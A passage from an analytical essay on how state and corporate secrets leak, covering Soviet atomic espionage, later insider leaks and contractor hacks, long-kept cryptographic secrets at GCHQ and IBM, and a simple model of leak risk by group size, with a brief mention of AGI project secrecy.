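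The Soviet designers thought copying was quicker. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to build a bomb fast. The spies also supplied smaller details that helped. A writer in The New York Review of Books thinks their reports on working plutonium metal, including the use of gallium, must have saved months of trial and error.

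The scientists also had personal reasons to want certainty. A story circulated that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed, and that after it succeeded he replaced "execution" with "Hero of Socialist Labor". Holloway doesn't believe the list existed, but he thinks the story reflects how the scientists understood their position.

### Bomb design or plutonium?

A better way to value a stolen secret, in AI as in weapons, is to check whether it shortens the project's critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date. Help with any other step saves no time. A bomb needs a working design and enough fissile material, and a project can work on both at once, so the test has to wait for whichever is ready later. If the plutonium will not be ready until 1949, a stolen design that is ready in 1946 allows a test no sooner than a home-made design that is ready in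 1948.

The table sets out both lines of work, using dates from Ord, Holloway and the encyclopedia article *Soviet atomic bomb project*.

| Date | Bomb design | Fissile material |
|---|---|---|
| March 1943 | | Spies report that a reactor can run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb |
| March 1945 | Spies report that implosion could be useful | |
| After May 1945 | | A Soviet mission finds 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany |
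| October 1945 | Fuchs supplies a very detailed account of the implosion bomb | |
| Spring 1946 | The Soviet weapons laboratory opens | |
| 1946 | | Prospectors find large uranium deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany |
| December 1946 | | The first experimental reactor starts |
| Mid-1948 | | The first production reactor starts |
| Mid-1949 | | Chemists separate the first plutonium metal |
| 29 August 1949 | Test | Test |

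The designers had a detailed description of the American bomb almost four years before the test, but they got the plutonium metal at most a few months before it. This strongly suggests that the plutonium supply determined when they could test.

Other evidence supports this. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the project could not meet that date. Holloway says that faults closed the first reactor for a year. He is probably rounding up, since only about a year separates the start of the production reactor from the first plutonium metal, but the shutdown directly delayed the bomb. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that uranium was the bottleneck, and in his essay he names the uranium shortage and damaged heavy industry among the factors that slowed the project most. The Soviets had begun working out the physics in the middle of the war.

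According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project in 1951, and about half of them were mining or prospecting for uranium. About 200,000 were mining it in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany, and more than 100,000 were mining or prospecting in the Soviet Union. Ord calculates that the American project spent only 4 per cent of its money on Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, and 80 per cent on the production sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

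The uranium oxide from Germany is a good example of help with the critical path. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found it hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year on the experimental reactor. If he was right, one lucky find of raw material may have saved as much time as all the Soviet spies together did, by the lower estimates.

The stolen design was ready long before the plutonium, but that doesn't show it was worthless, because it may have been ready only because the spies had supplied it. Without Fuchs and Hall, Soviet physicists might not have discovered the plutonium-240 problem until they had reactor plutonium to test, perhaps as late as 1948 or 1949. If they had been counting on a gun-type bomb, they would then have had to start work on implosion with their plutonium already in production, and the date of the first bomb would have depended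 on how long the design took.

We can only guess how long that would have taken. Ord thinks the Americans probably could not have made implosion work in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. The Soviets could instead have waited for enriched uranium and built a gun-type bomb. At the pace of their actual enrichment programme, that would have meant 1951 at the earliest, which fits Holloway's estimate. Spies gave that programme some help, so it might have been slower without them, but it might also have been faster if the project had assigned more people to it. A saving of about two years is therefore plausible, assuming Soviet physicists would not have anticipated the problem by themselves.

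The spies' reports on reactors affected the critical path more directly. In 1940 Soviet scientists had considered only reactors with uranium mixed evenly through the moderator, the material that slows the neutrons. They correctly worked out that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they could not make. In 1943 they learned from espionage that the British and Americans were planning to use natural uranium. They then looked at uneven arrangements and, Ord writes, almost immediately found the right one, with lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator in a lattice. They needed very little detail from the spies, because knowing that somebody else thought natural uranium could work was enough to send them back to the problem.

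Even so, learning something two years early does not save two years if hardly anyone is working on it. The Soviet project had about 20 scientists in 1943. In May 1945, after years of intelligence, Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin for only about 400 more people. The crash programme began on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. A lack of political commitment had been holding the project back, and the public use of the bomb did much more to change that than the spies' reports had.

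### What the Americans published

Some of what the Soviets learned was in the Smyth Report, which the US government published on 12 August 1945. The report covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion.

Groves wanted a clear line between public and secret information before his scientists scattered, so that anyone who gave away the secrets could be prosecuted. Without one, journalists and tens of thousands of former employees would have let things out piecemeal, with nobody choosing what to withhold. Officials also felt that citizens of a democracy should know about something so important, and that the Soviets could find out most of it anyway. According to Gordin, a fact could be published if a well-equipped laboratory could discover it within one or two years.

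That test allowed the report to reveal quite a lot. Most historians credit the spies with saving about a year or two at most, although savings on separate problems would not simply add up, since a rival's laboratories can work on several at once. Groves judged information by how technical it was, while his critics worried more about the general outline. Szilard said the report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel". Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong.

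Historians disagree about how useful the report was to Moscow. Ord says it was of relatively little use, because the Soviets already knew much of what was in it, and that it mainly confirmed reports from spies they did not fully trust. Gordin thinks it was very important. He argues that most of the information the Soviets needed was public, including how many plants to build and the basic order of the processes. The Soviets translated the report and distributed it widely.

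The two views are more compatible than they seem. Kurchatov and Beria may have learned little from the Smyth Report, but they could give it to the thousands of engineers and factory workers who had to build the industry and could not be shown stolen documents. Since making the fissile material was the slow part, the report may have saved more time than some of the best stolen secrets.

Publication also limits how much time can be credited to the spies. When a fact appeared in both their reports and the Smyth Report, espionage brought it to Moscow earlier only by the time between the two. Ord cites an estimate by the historian Richard Rhodes that spying saved two years, mainly because the Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945. This looks too high for that one fact. The Soviet project was tiny for most of that period, and American, British and German scientists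 had each thought of using plutonium by early 1941, so Soviet scientists might well have done so before the Smyth Report came out. The spies' lead on implosion, however, did not end in August 1945, because the Americans had not published it.

*Notes on Dark Sun*, a commentary on Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, points out that some American help was official. During the Lend-Lease years, the Soviets openly asked for reactor materials, including a kilogram of purified uranium. The Americans agreed but deliberately sent impure uranium.

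### The hydrogen bomb

Espionage seems to have done much less for the Soviet hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms. In 1948 Fuchs passed on a design known as the classical Super, which Teller and others had discussed at Los Alamos two years earlier. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever built it. The Soviet leaders set up two groups to study hydrogen bombs and gave Fuchs's information to Zeldovich's group but not to Igor Tamm's. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953.

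The 1953 bomb alternated layers of fissile material and fusion fuel, which limited how powerful it could be. The United States had already tested a different kind in November 1952, with an explosion about 25 times as large. The Soviets tested their own equivalent in November 1955. Holloway doubts that they copied it, because the project's chiefs said in a letter to the political leadership that month that they didn't know whether the Americans had come up with the same idea. The Kirkus review of his book calls the Soviet hydrogen bomb largely an indigenous achievement.

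The Soviets were about three years behind on the advanced hydrogen bomb and four on the atomic bomb, even though espionage had helped them much less with the hydrogen bomb. This supports Holloway's high opinion of their scientists. But the comparison is not a fair test of how much spying helped, because by the 1950s the Soviet Union had the laboratories, reactors and political commitment that it had lacked in 1945.

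### Did a year or two matter?

Saving even a little time might have mattered a lot if it changed what Stalin was willing to do. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev connect the bomb to the Korean War. In 1948, the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin refused because he feared that the Americans would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter them.

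On this argument, the spies only needed to save the Soviets about a year. North Korea invaded in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test, so a delay of that length would have left Stalin without a tested bomb when he had to decide whether to support the invasion. The argument could hold even if Gordin is right that the stolen data saved no time, because a design the Soviets developed themselves would have been more likely to fail at its first test, and a failure in August 1949 might have delayed the first success until after the invasion.

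The bomb was only one of several things that changed between Stalin's two answers. In 1949 the United States withdrew its combat troops from South Korea, and the Communists won the civil war in China. Either event might have persuaded Stalin that an invasion had become safer. His own nuclear force was still very small, and the Soviet Union did not test a second bomb until September 1951. He had said in 1946 that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves, though he had good reason to say that while only the Americans had them. Evidence that the bomb encouraged him in 1950 therefore doesn't show that he would have refused Kim again without it.

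## How did later nuclear and defence secrets get out?

In most of the best-known losses of nuclear and defence secrets since 1949, the person responsible was already allowed to handle at least some of what they took. Some acted for money or for their own country, and others wanted the public to know what a government was doing. Theft by outsiders grew once defence contractors connected their computers to the internet.

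### A weak partner: A. Q. Khan and Urenco

Agents of Pakistan and Iraq stole Urenco's gas centrifuge technology in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Hibbs and Rengifo (2013). Urenco is a uranium enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up by treaty. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas very fast to separate out the uranium-235, and they can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material.

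Pakistan's source was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that subcontracted for Urenco's Dutch partner; he never worked for Urenco itself. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that within a week he was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo. He had no clearance for the plant, but his employers agreed to this visit and many later ones. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering his services. Late that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges, which gave him 16 unsupervised days with them.

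Dutch intelligence had been watching Khan almost from the start, because he kept asking about technical matters outside his own work. In October 1975 FDO moved him away from enrichment. He left for Pakistan that December with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

The list of suppliers may have been as useful to Pakistan as the blueprints. The Soviet Union had to build most of its nuclear industry itself, but Pakistan could order parts from the firms that already made them for Urenco, and it started doing so in August 1975, before Khan left. Pakistan also gained Khan, who had more than three years' experience of the work. His laboratory enriched uranium for the first time in April 1978, 28 months after his departure.

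The radio programme Argos (2005) quoted a secret Dutch government inquiry as concluding that Khan had been in a position to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges. People had previously assumed that he took outdated designs. The inquiry established what he could have learned, but this doesn't prove that he took it all.

The Dutch noticed Khan in time but made little use of what they knew. In a British parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (1979), a speaker asked why they had not told their British and West German partners for four years. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reports a partial explanation given decades later by Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister in 1975 and later prime minister. He said American intelligence had preferred to let Khan go and follow him. Laufer also reports that American officials twice talked the Dutch out of arresting Khan, but places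 this in the late 1970s and early 1980s. A Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence in 1983, but he had the conviction overturned two years later because he had never received a proper summons.

Following Khan didn't work very well either. In the mid-1980s he reportedly began ordering twice as many centrifuge components as Pakistan needed and selling the surplus. Western intelligence services apparently missed this completely. Iran had reportedly received more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies by 1995. From 1997 Libya bought complete centrifuges, parts for many more and eventually blueprints for a bomb. Khan probably supplied North Korea too, though the dates and details are uncertain. Iraq is thought to have turned him down in 1990 because it suspected a sting, much as Beria had suspected the first reports from Soviet spies.

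Khan's network collapsed in October 2003, when a German ship bound for Libya was found carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges. Diplomats told the Los Angeles Times that the equipment inspectors saw in Libya was clearly based on Dutch and German designs (*Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*). Khan confessed on television in February 2004, nearly thirty years after he left FDO.

### A paid insider: John Walker

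John Walker, a US Navy radio specialist, sold the Soviet Union key lists for the Navy's cipher machines. These lists tell operators which settings to use when scrambling messages, and the settings change regularly. To read the messages, an enemy needs to know both the settings and how the machine works.

Walker was short of money because a bar he had opened was doing badly. In October 1967 he copied a key list at the submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and the next day walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with it. *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (USNI News, 2014) gives that date and notes that Walker and two KGB officers involved all agreed on it. *Decade of the Spy*, an official counterintelligence history, gives late 1968.

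In January 1968 Walker delivered a key list for the KW-7, another cipher machine. Later that month North Korea captured an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, with a KW-7 and its manuals on board. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy knew about the captured machine, but the KW-7 was the cipher machine that American forces used most. Losing a machine is tolerable if the keys are safe, and the Navy did not know that Walker was selling them. CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* compares this with the German navy in the Second World War, which also kept using ciphers without realising that the enemy could read them.

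Film limited how much Walker could take. The KGB wanted only two deliveries a year, and at first each had to fit inside a soda can. Walker estimated that photographing only 20 of the hundreds of messages that crossed his desk during a watch would have used more than 100 rolls over six months. He got more material by recruiting others. His friend Jerry Whitworth, another Navy radioman, handed over 25 to 50 rolls at a time, and his son Michael copied more than 1,500 documents on an aircraft carrier.

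Vitaliy Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, said the keys had let the Soviets decipher more than a million messages. He had learned this from briefings after Walker's arrest. Although he had worked on security at the Soviet embassy in Washington, the KGB had guarded the operation so closely that he had not known about it before then. Walker claimed that he had mostly supplied old key lists. Few people believe him, and old keys would still have deciphered any messages the Soviets had recorded while those keys were in use. The Navy would have most feared the Soviets using this advantage in a war, but the two countries never fought one.

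American counterintelligence seems to have had no idea the ring existed. Walker's wife, Barbara, found out within about a year but did not tell the FBI until November 1984, after their divorce. The agent who interviewed her saw her drink a large glass of vodka, decided that alcohol and resentment might explain her story, and recommended no follow-up. A supervisor found the report a month later during a routine check of inactive files. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, more than 17 years after he had walked into the embassy.

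### Insiders with a cause or a grievance

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona, smuggled in a camera and took about sixty photographs before he lost his job in 1985. The *Sunday Times* published his account in October 1986. Experts who studied his evidence estimated that Israel had enough plutonium for 100 to 200 bombs. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Foreign governments already thought that Israel had nuclear weapons, so the new information was the estimated number. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

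By 2010, one person could take far more than the sixty photographs of 1985. Early that year Chelsea Manning, an American army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks 250,000 diplomatic cables and about 500,000 army reports, according to Military Wiki's *Chelsea Manning*. Threatpost reports that, by her own account, she copied files onto a disc disguised as a Lady Gaga CD. In *Witness*, O'Brien contrasts this with the 7,000 pages of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked in 1971.

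Manning did not have to break into anything to get the cables, because the State Department had marked them for distribution on a network that other departments could use. Nothing she leaked was classified above Secret, the level below Top Secret. The Army did not detect the copying, and arrested her in May only after she told an online acquaintance, Adrian Lamo, who reported her.

The damage was smaller than the volume of documents suggests. A government review covered more than 740,000 pages, according to BuzzFeed News, which obtained a redacted copy. The Washington Times (2017) reports that the reviewers expected the Afghan documents to have no significant strategic impact on American operations, but they warned of possible "serious damage" to intelligence sources, informants and the Afghan population.

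Edward Snowden had wider access because he looked after the computers. In 2012 he was a contractor at the Hawaii site of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) says that he began mass downloads on 12 July 2012 and removed more than 1.5 million documents. None of his methods needed advanced skill. He used two ordinary download programs that the NSA kept on its classified networks, and simple scripts that fetched numbered pages in sequence. He also searched colleagues' personal drives and persuaded several colleagues to give him their security credentials.

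A fellow administrator noticed how much storage Snowden was using and asked about it. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. The NSA's systems raised no alarm about the traffic, because his job involved moving large numbers of files between servers. In May 2013 he told his supervisor that he needed medical leave, then flew to Hong Kong. His employer reported him to NSA security on 5 June, the day the first newspaper article appeared.

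The committee's account of how Snowden copied the documents is fairly detailed and rests largely on NSA records. Its claims about his character and the damage he did are harder to judge. A writer for Common Dreams (2016) called the committee's published summary "aggressively dishonest" and one-sided. The committee did not interview Snowden, and it relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with his co-workers. It also counted all 1.5 million documents as compromised, though Snowden insists he has never shared the full set with anyone. The Defense Department could not check this, so it had to plan as though he had.

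Snowden's motive is also in dispute. He said his breaking point was the Director of National Intelligence's testimony to Congress in March 2013. His downloads started eight months earlier, two weeks after he was reprimanded for copying a senior executive into an argument about a software update. The timing undermines his account of the trigger, but he could have resented his managers and also objected to surveillance.

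Joshua Schulte had a clearer grievance. He wrote hacking tools for the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence and had fallen out with another developer. After a transfer in March 2016, he restored his own administrator rights to a project he no longer worked on. Managers noticed, warned him and took administrator rights away from all the developers. But he had secretly left an administrator session open on one server, according to *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. On 20 April, after his colleagues had gone home, he used that session to copy the backups of the centre's entire tool archive, then deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the material to WikiLeaks from his home computer.

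The CIA learned in March 2017 that its hacking tools had been stolen, when WikiLeaks announced that it had them. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) puts the theft at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is wide because nobody was monitoring users on the network. Staff shared administrator passwords, and the CIA had no effective controls on removable drives. The task force conceded that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

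Prosecutors said the leak had cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars. Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) called the leak largely inconsequential, since most of the material was instruction manuals for old tools. Both can be right, because outsiders may gain little from an old manual, while the agency that wrote it has to assume that its targets can now recognise the tool.

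Jack Teixeira, a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, shared classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with friends in a Discord chat group. He seems mainly to have wanted to impress his friends, which is not one of the usual motives. He shared material for more than a year, until the documents spread to larger sites and reached the newspapers in April 2023. The FBI arrested him within days, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years. His superiors had already caught him looking at intelligence he did not need and told him to stop, but he kept his access.

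Digital storage made most of these leaks far larger than what a spy with a camera could have taken. Even the lower estimate of Schulte's theft equals 11.6 million pages by the CIA's conversion, over a thousand times the roughly 10,000 pages that Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project. Schulte copied it in one evening. More pages do not mean more value, since Fuchs and Hall's warning about the plutonium gun fits in a sentence. But a spy with a camera had to choose what to photograph, which took time and some understanding of the subject, while Snowden could take everything and leave the sorting for later.

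### Break-ins through contractors

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that several allied countries helped to develop, so many companies held its design data on their networks. In April 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the jet's design and electronics. Officials said the most sensitive material was safe because contractors kept it on computers not connected to the internet.

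Smaller suppliers were easier targets. In 2016 an intruder spent months inside the network of an Australian engineering subcontractor and took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 and other military equipment. None of the data was classified, though American export rules restricted it. The firm had about fifty employees and one person to run its computers. Like FDO, it was at the far end of a chain of contracts and had weaker security than the companies at the top.

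Intruders also benefit from someone who knows what to look for. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2016 to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on military aircraft. He told the hackers which people and companies to target and which files to take, and he translated some of the stolen data.

It is hard to say how much this helped China. Its newer fighters look somewhat like American ones, but aircraft built to meet similar requirements often look alike. China also kept using Russian engines in its early stealth fighters for years. If engines were the main cause of delay, stolen drawings of the F-35's airframe would have done little to bring the aircraft into service sooner.

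### The W-88 and the wrong suspect

In 1995 an unknown person gave American intelligence a Chinese document with accurate details of the W-88, a submarine-launched warhead and the most advanced in the American nuclear arsenal. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the person, for reasons that remain unclear. The document showed that China knew some secret facts about the warhead, but not who had supplied them or whether China had the full design.

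Investigators at the Department of Energy focused on Los Alamos, particularly on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist who had worked on weapons codes there. But the same information had also gone to other laboratories, the military and contractors, and hundreds of people could have seen it. A later Justice Department review criticised the investigators for settling on Lee too early and leaving most other possible sources unexamined.

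In May 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report that accused China of stealing information on the W-88 and six other warheads. Scholars at Stanford University replied that the Cox Report made serious errors and drew conclusions that its evidence did not support. China had competent weapons scientists, so a warhead's similarity to an American one did not by itself prove theft.

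In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling secret information, but not with giving anything to China. He had broken the rules by copying a large quantity of weapons codes onto an insecure computer and portable tapes, and investigators never found some of the tapes. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, the government dropped the other 58, and the judge apologised for how it had treated him. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid him about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks about him. Nobody has publicly identified the source of the W-88 data.

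The mistake harmed the laboratories as well as Lee. If someone had passed on the information, that person had years to retire or destroy evidence while investigators pursued Lee. Some Asian American organisations urged scientists not to apply for jobs at the weapons laboratories.

In an earlier case, the United States did itself far more harm by acting on an unproven suspicion. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the US military on rockets. In 1950 officials accused him of having been a communist, which he denied, and withdrew his clearance. When he tried to leave for China, they detained him, then kept him under restrictions for five years, partly so that what he knew would go out of date. They deported him in 1955 as part of an exchange involving American prisoners, and the following year China put him in charge of its new missile research academy.

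Qian may have been loyal to the United States in 1950, in which case the government drove him out. Even if he was not, it gave China one of the world's leading rocket scientists, who could train others, as no stolen document could. China had little missile industry when he arrived, and in 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

### Did the reforms work?

| Case | Time before the owner acted or knew | How it came to light | Next breach after the reforms |
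|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | Suspected early; left after three and a half years | Dutch surveillance | Iraq also obtained Urenco technology |
| Walker | More than 17 years | His former wife | Manning copied files to a disc |
| Vanunu | About a year | He went to a newspaper | None publicly known at Dimona on that scale |
| Manning | A few months | An online acquaintance | Snowden, two years later |
| Snowden | About 11 months | Newspapers | Schulte, at another agency |
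| Schulte | Nearly 11 months | WikiLeaks | Teixeira, in the Air National Guard |
| Teixeira | More than a year | The documents spread online | Too recent to judge |
| F-35 data | Months or longer | Varied by intrusion | Further thefts from contractors |
| W-88 | Unknown | A Chinese document | Source never found |

Monitoring systems exposed almost none of these people. Insiders noticed three of them beforehand. The Dutch watched Khan, the CIA warned Schulte, and Teixeira's superiors told him to stop, but these modest steps left all three able to do more harm. To catch thieves among its own staff, a project would have to act on weak signs, which can go wrong, as Lee's case shows.

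Most of the reforms came too late or covered too little to prevent the next breach. According to Hansard (1979), the Dutch prime minister assured Britain in December 1979 that everything possible was being done to prevent another Khan. German engineers still supplied Iraq with Urenco designs in the late 1980s. After the spy cases of the mid-1980s, an official complained to the U.S. Naval Institute that the big increases in defence budgets were over by the time the security staff had proposals ready. In October 2011, after Manning's leaks, President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up insider-threat programmes, but Snowden began downloading documents nine months later.

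The NSA's response to Snowden was more ambitious, with 40 measures. In 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. The following year auditors tested seven they considered especially important. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) concluded that the agency had carried out two effectively, two partly and three ineffectively. The NSA had not reduced the number of people with special access to its systems, or the number allowed to move data onto removable drives. The auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

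Schulte's theft took place that same spring at another agency, the CIA. The CIA had improved security on its main office network but let the developers of its hacking tools run their own network, partly because they wanted to work quickly. According to the CIA task force, the agency had known from earlier breaches elsewhere which safeguards it needed but had been too slow to install them.

This record is biased against the reforms, because a leak that a new rule prevents never appears in it. Schulte's case contains one sign that protection can help. The CIA kept the finished versions of its tools in a separate store called the Gold folder, which held several terabytes and had better security than the rest of the network. The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never obtained the folder, partly because WikiLeaks kept publishing older versions of the tools when the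 folder held newer ones that were easier to use in an attack.

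## Which secret programmes held, and how does size affect the risk?

A programme that is still secret never appears in the historical record. The Fuchs, Walker and Snowden cases are all failures of secrecy, so they cannot give a failure rate. Suppose that out of 100 secret programmes, ten leaked to the press and another five were eventually declassified. The public would know of fifteen programmes and might conclude that two-thirds of secret programmes leak, when the true figure was one in ten.

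Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, reports the philosopher David Coady's version of this point, that nobody can give an example of a secret that is still being kept, however many there are. Hagen is objecting to the dismissal of conspiracy theories on the ground that somebody would have talked, but the statistical point holds whatever one thinks of the theories. Coady also argues that a conspiracy can succeed even if it is later exposed, because many plans need secrecy only until they have worked. An AGI project that needs a year's lead is one such plan.

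Undetected spying biases the record the other way, by making programmes look more secure than they were. In 1944, for example, the Manhattan Project looked secure to its own historians. Nobody can count the surviving secrets or the undetected thefts, so we can't tell which bias is larger.

### Secrets that lasted

Some of the best evidence of long-kept secrets comes from cryptography, where the people who kept them have since explained what they knew and when. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need by having the recipient publish one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keep a second, secret key that unlocks it. Secure banking and online shopping now depend on this technique.

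Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked it out first. In Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the story begins with an earlier American idea, in which the receiver of a message does all the work of hiding it. The US government promptly classified that idea, and it intrigued James Ellis at GCHQ. Ellis wrote two papers in 1970 on whether such a system was possible, which GCHQ has since released, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks described what was essentially RSA, a method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Malcolm Williamson added a second method in 1974. (NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the factoring method, but Schneier credits Cocks.)

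The Americans Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. NSA's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that they did not know about the British work. GCHQ said nothing until December 1997, when it released the first of six papers written between 1970 and 1987. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel.

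GCHQ kept its papers on non-secret encryption secret for 27 years but had the idea to itself for only six. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis defends the secrecy by arguing that cryptography is worth most when possible adversaries know least about it. That is a good reason for the first six years of secrecy. After 1976, adversaries could read about the idea in the open literature, and much of what GCHQ was still hiding was that it had been first.

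Outsiders took longer to rediscover another cryptographic secret, held by IBM. In the early 1970s a banking customer asked the company for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. The result became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. While designing it, IBM's team discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now known as differential cryptanalysis.

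The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way and studies how the difference changes. This helps because DES mixes in the key with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings of bits and marks where they differ. If *a* and *b* are corresponding parts of the two messages and *k* is part of the unknown key, then

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

and the key drops out. DES next passes the data through lookup tables. If certain differences going into a table tend to produce certain differences coming out, the attacker can follow a likely pattern through all sixteen rounds of the cipher and then work back to the key.

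In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) writes that he and his IBM colleagues knew about this attack by 1974 and chose the lookup tables to defeat it. They published the whole cipher but not their reasons for the design. After discussions with the NSA, they decided that publishing those reasons would reveal the attack and weaken an American advantage over other countries. Their silence led many people to suspect that they were hiding a deliberate weakness.

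Two Israeli cryptographers, Biham and Shamir, began working on the same attack in 1988 and published it in the early 1990s. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) recounts that Coppersmith then revealed what IBM had kept secret for 18 years. They had already found signs of IBM's knowledge in the cipher. Almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker, while an attack on the full version still needed about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. They asked Coppersmith whether this was the strongest attack his team had known about, but he refused to say, so outsiders could not tell whether the team had a better one.

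Coppersmith names ten developers and mentions several consultants, and some people at the NSA also knew. Ord expects secrets to leak faster from a commercial firm in peacetime than from wartime committees, but IBM kept this one for 18 years, even though it was short enough to explain to a colleague over lunch. However, the group was small and an intelligence agency advised it. Neither IBM's record nor GCHQ's rules out a spy who quietly told another government.

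Such a spy did get into Ultra, the intelligence that Britain obtained by reading German ciphers during the Second World War. Thousands of people worked on it, and they kept it secret from Germany throughout the war and from the British public for long afterwards. But John Cairncross, who had sent Moscow the summary of the MAUD report, also worked at GCHQ and sent the Soviets important decrypts. Ord puts Cairncross's total at 5,832 documents, not all of them about the bomb. The Manhattan Project similarly kept its secrets from Germany but not from the Soviet Union.

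Large engineering programmes have also stayed secret. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for years before admitting it existed. The Soviet Union ran Biopreparat, a biological-weapons programme, under cover of civilian research. Thousands of employees kept its scale secret until Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had run one of its institutes and knew enough to expose the programme on his own.

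### The arithmetic of size

Pasechnik's case suggests that every extra person who knows a secret adds to the risk. Suppose *N* people know it, and each has a chance *p* of leaking it in any one year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay silent for *t* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *Nt* times. When *p* is small, that is very close to exp(−*Npt*), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

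1 − exp(−*Npt*)

The table works this out for two leak rates. Both are illustrations and not measurements.

| People who know | One year, *p* = 1 in 10,000 | One year, *p* = 1 in 1,000 | Ten years, *p* = 1 in 10,000 | Ten years, *p* = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 95% | 95% | Over 99% |

The risk depends only on the product of the three quantities, so 100 people keeping a secret for thirty years run the same risk as 3,000 people keeping it for one year. To keep the risk over one year below 10 per cent, a project could tell about 1,050 people at the lower rate but only about 105 at the higher one.

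A modest cut in numbers does little to protect a project that is already very likely to leak. At the higher rate, cutting a project from 3,000 people to 1,500 lowers the one-year risk from 95 per cent to 78 per cent. Such a project needs a drastic cut or a much lower *p*.

The formula also makes IBM's achievement look less remarkable. Ten people at the higher rate have only a 16 per cent chance of leaking in 18 years, so a group that size would usually keep the secret even if its members were no more discreet than anyone else. If 100 people really knew, the chance of a leak would have been 83 per cent, which would make their silence more impressive.

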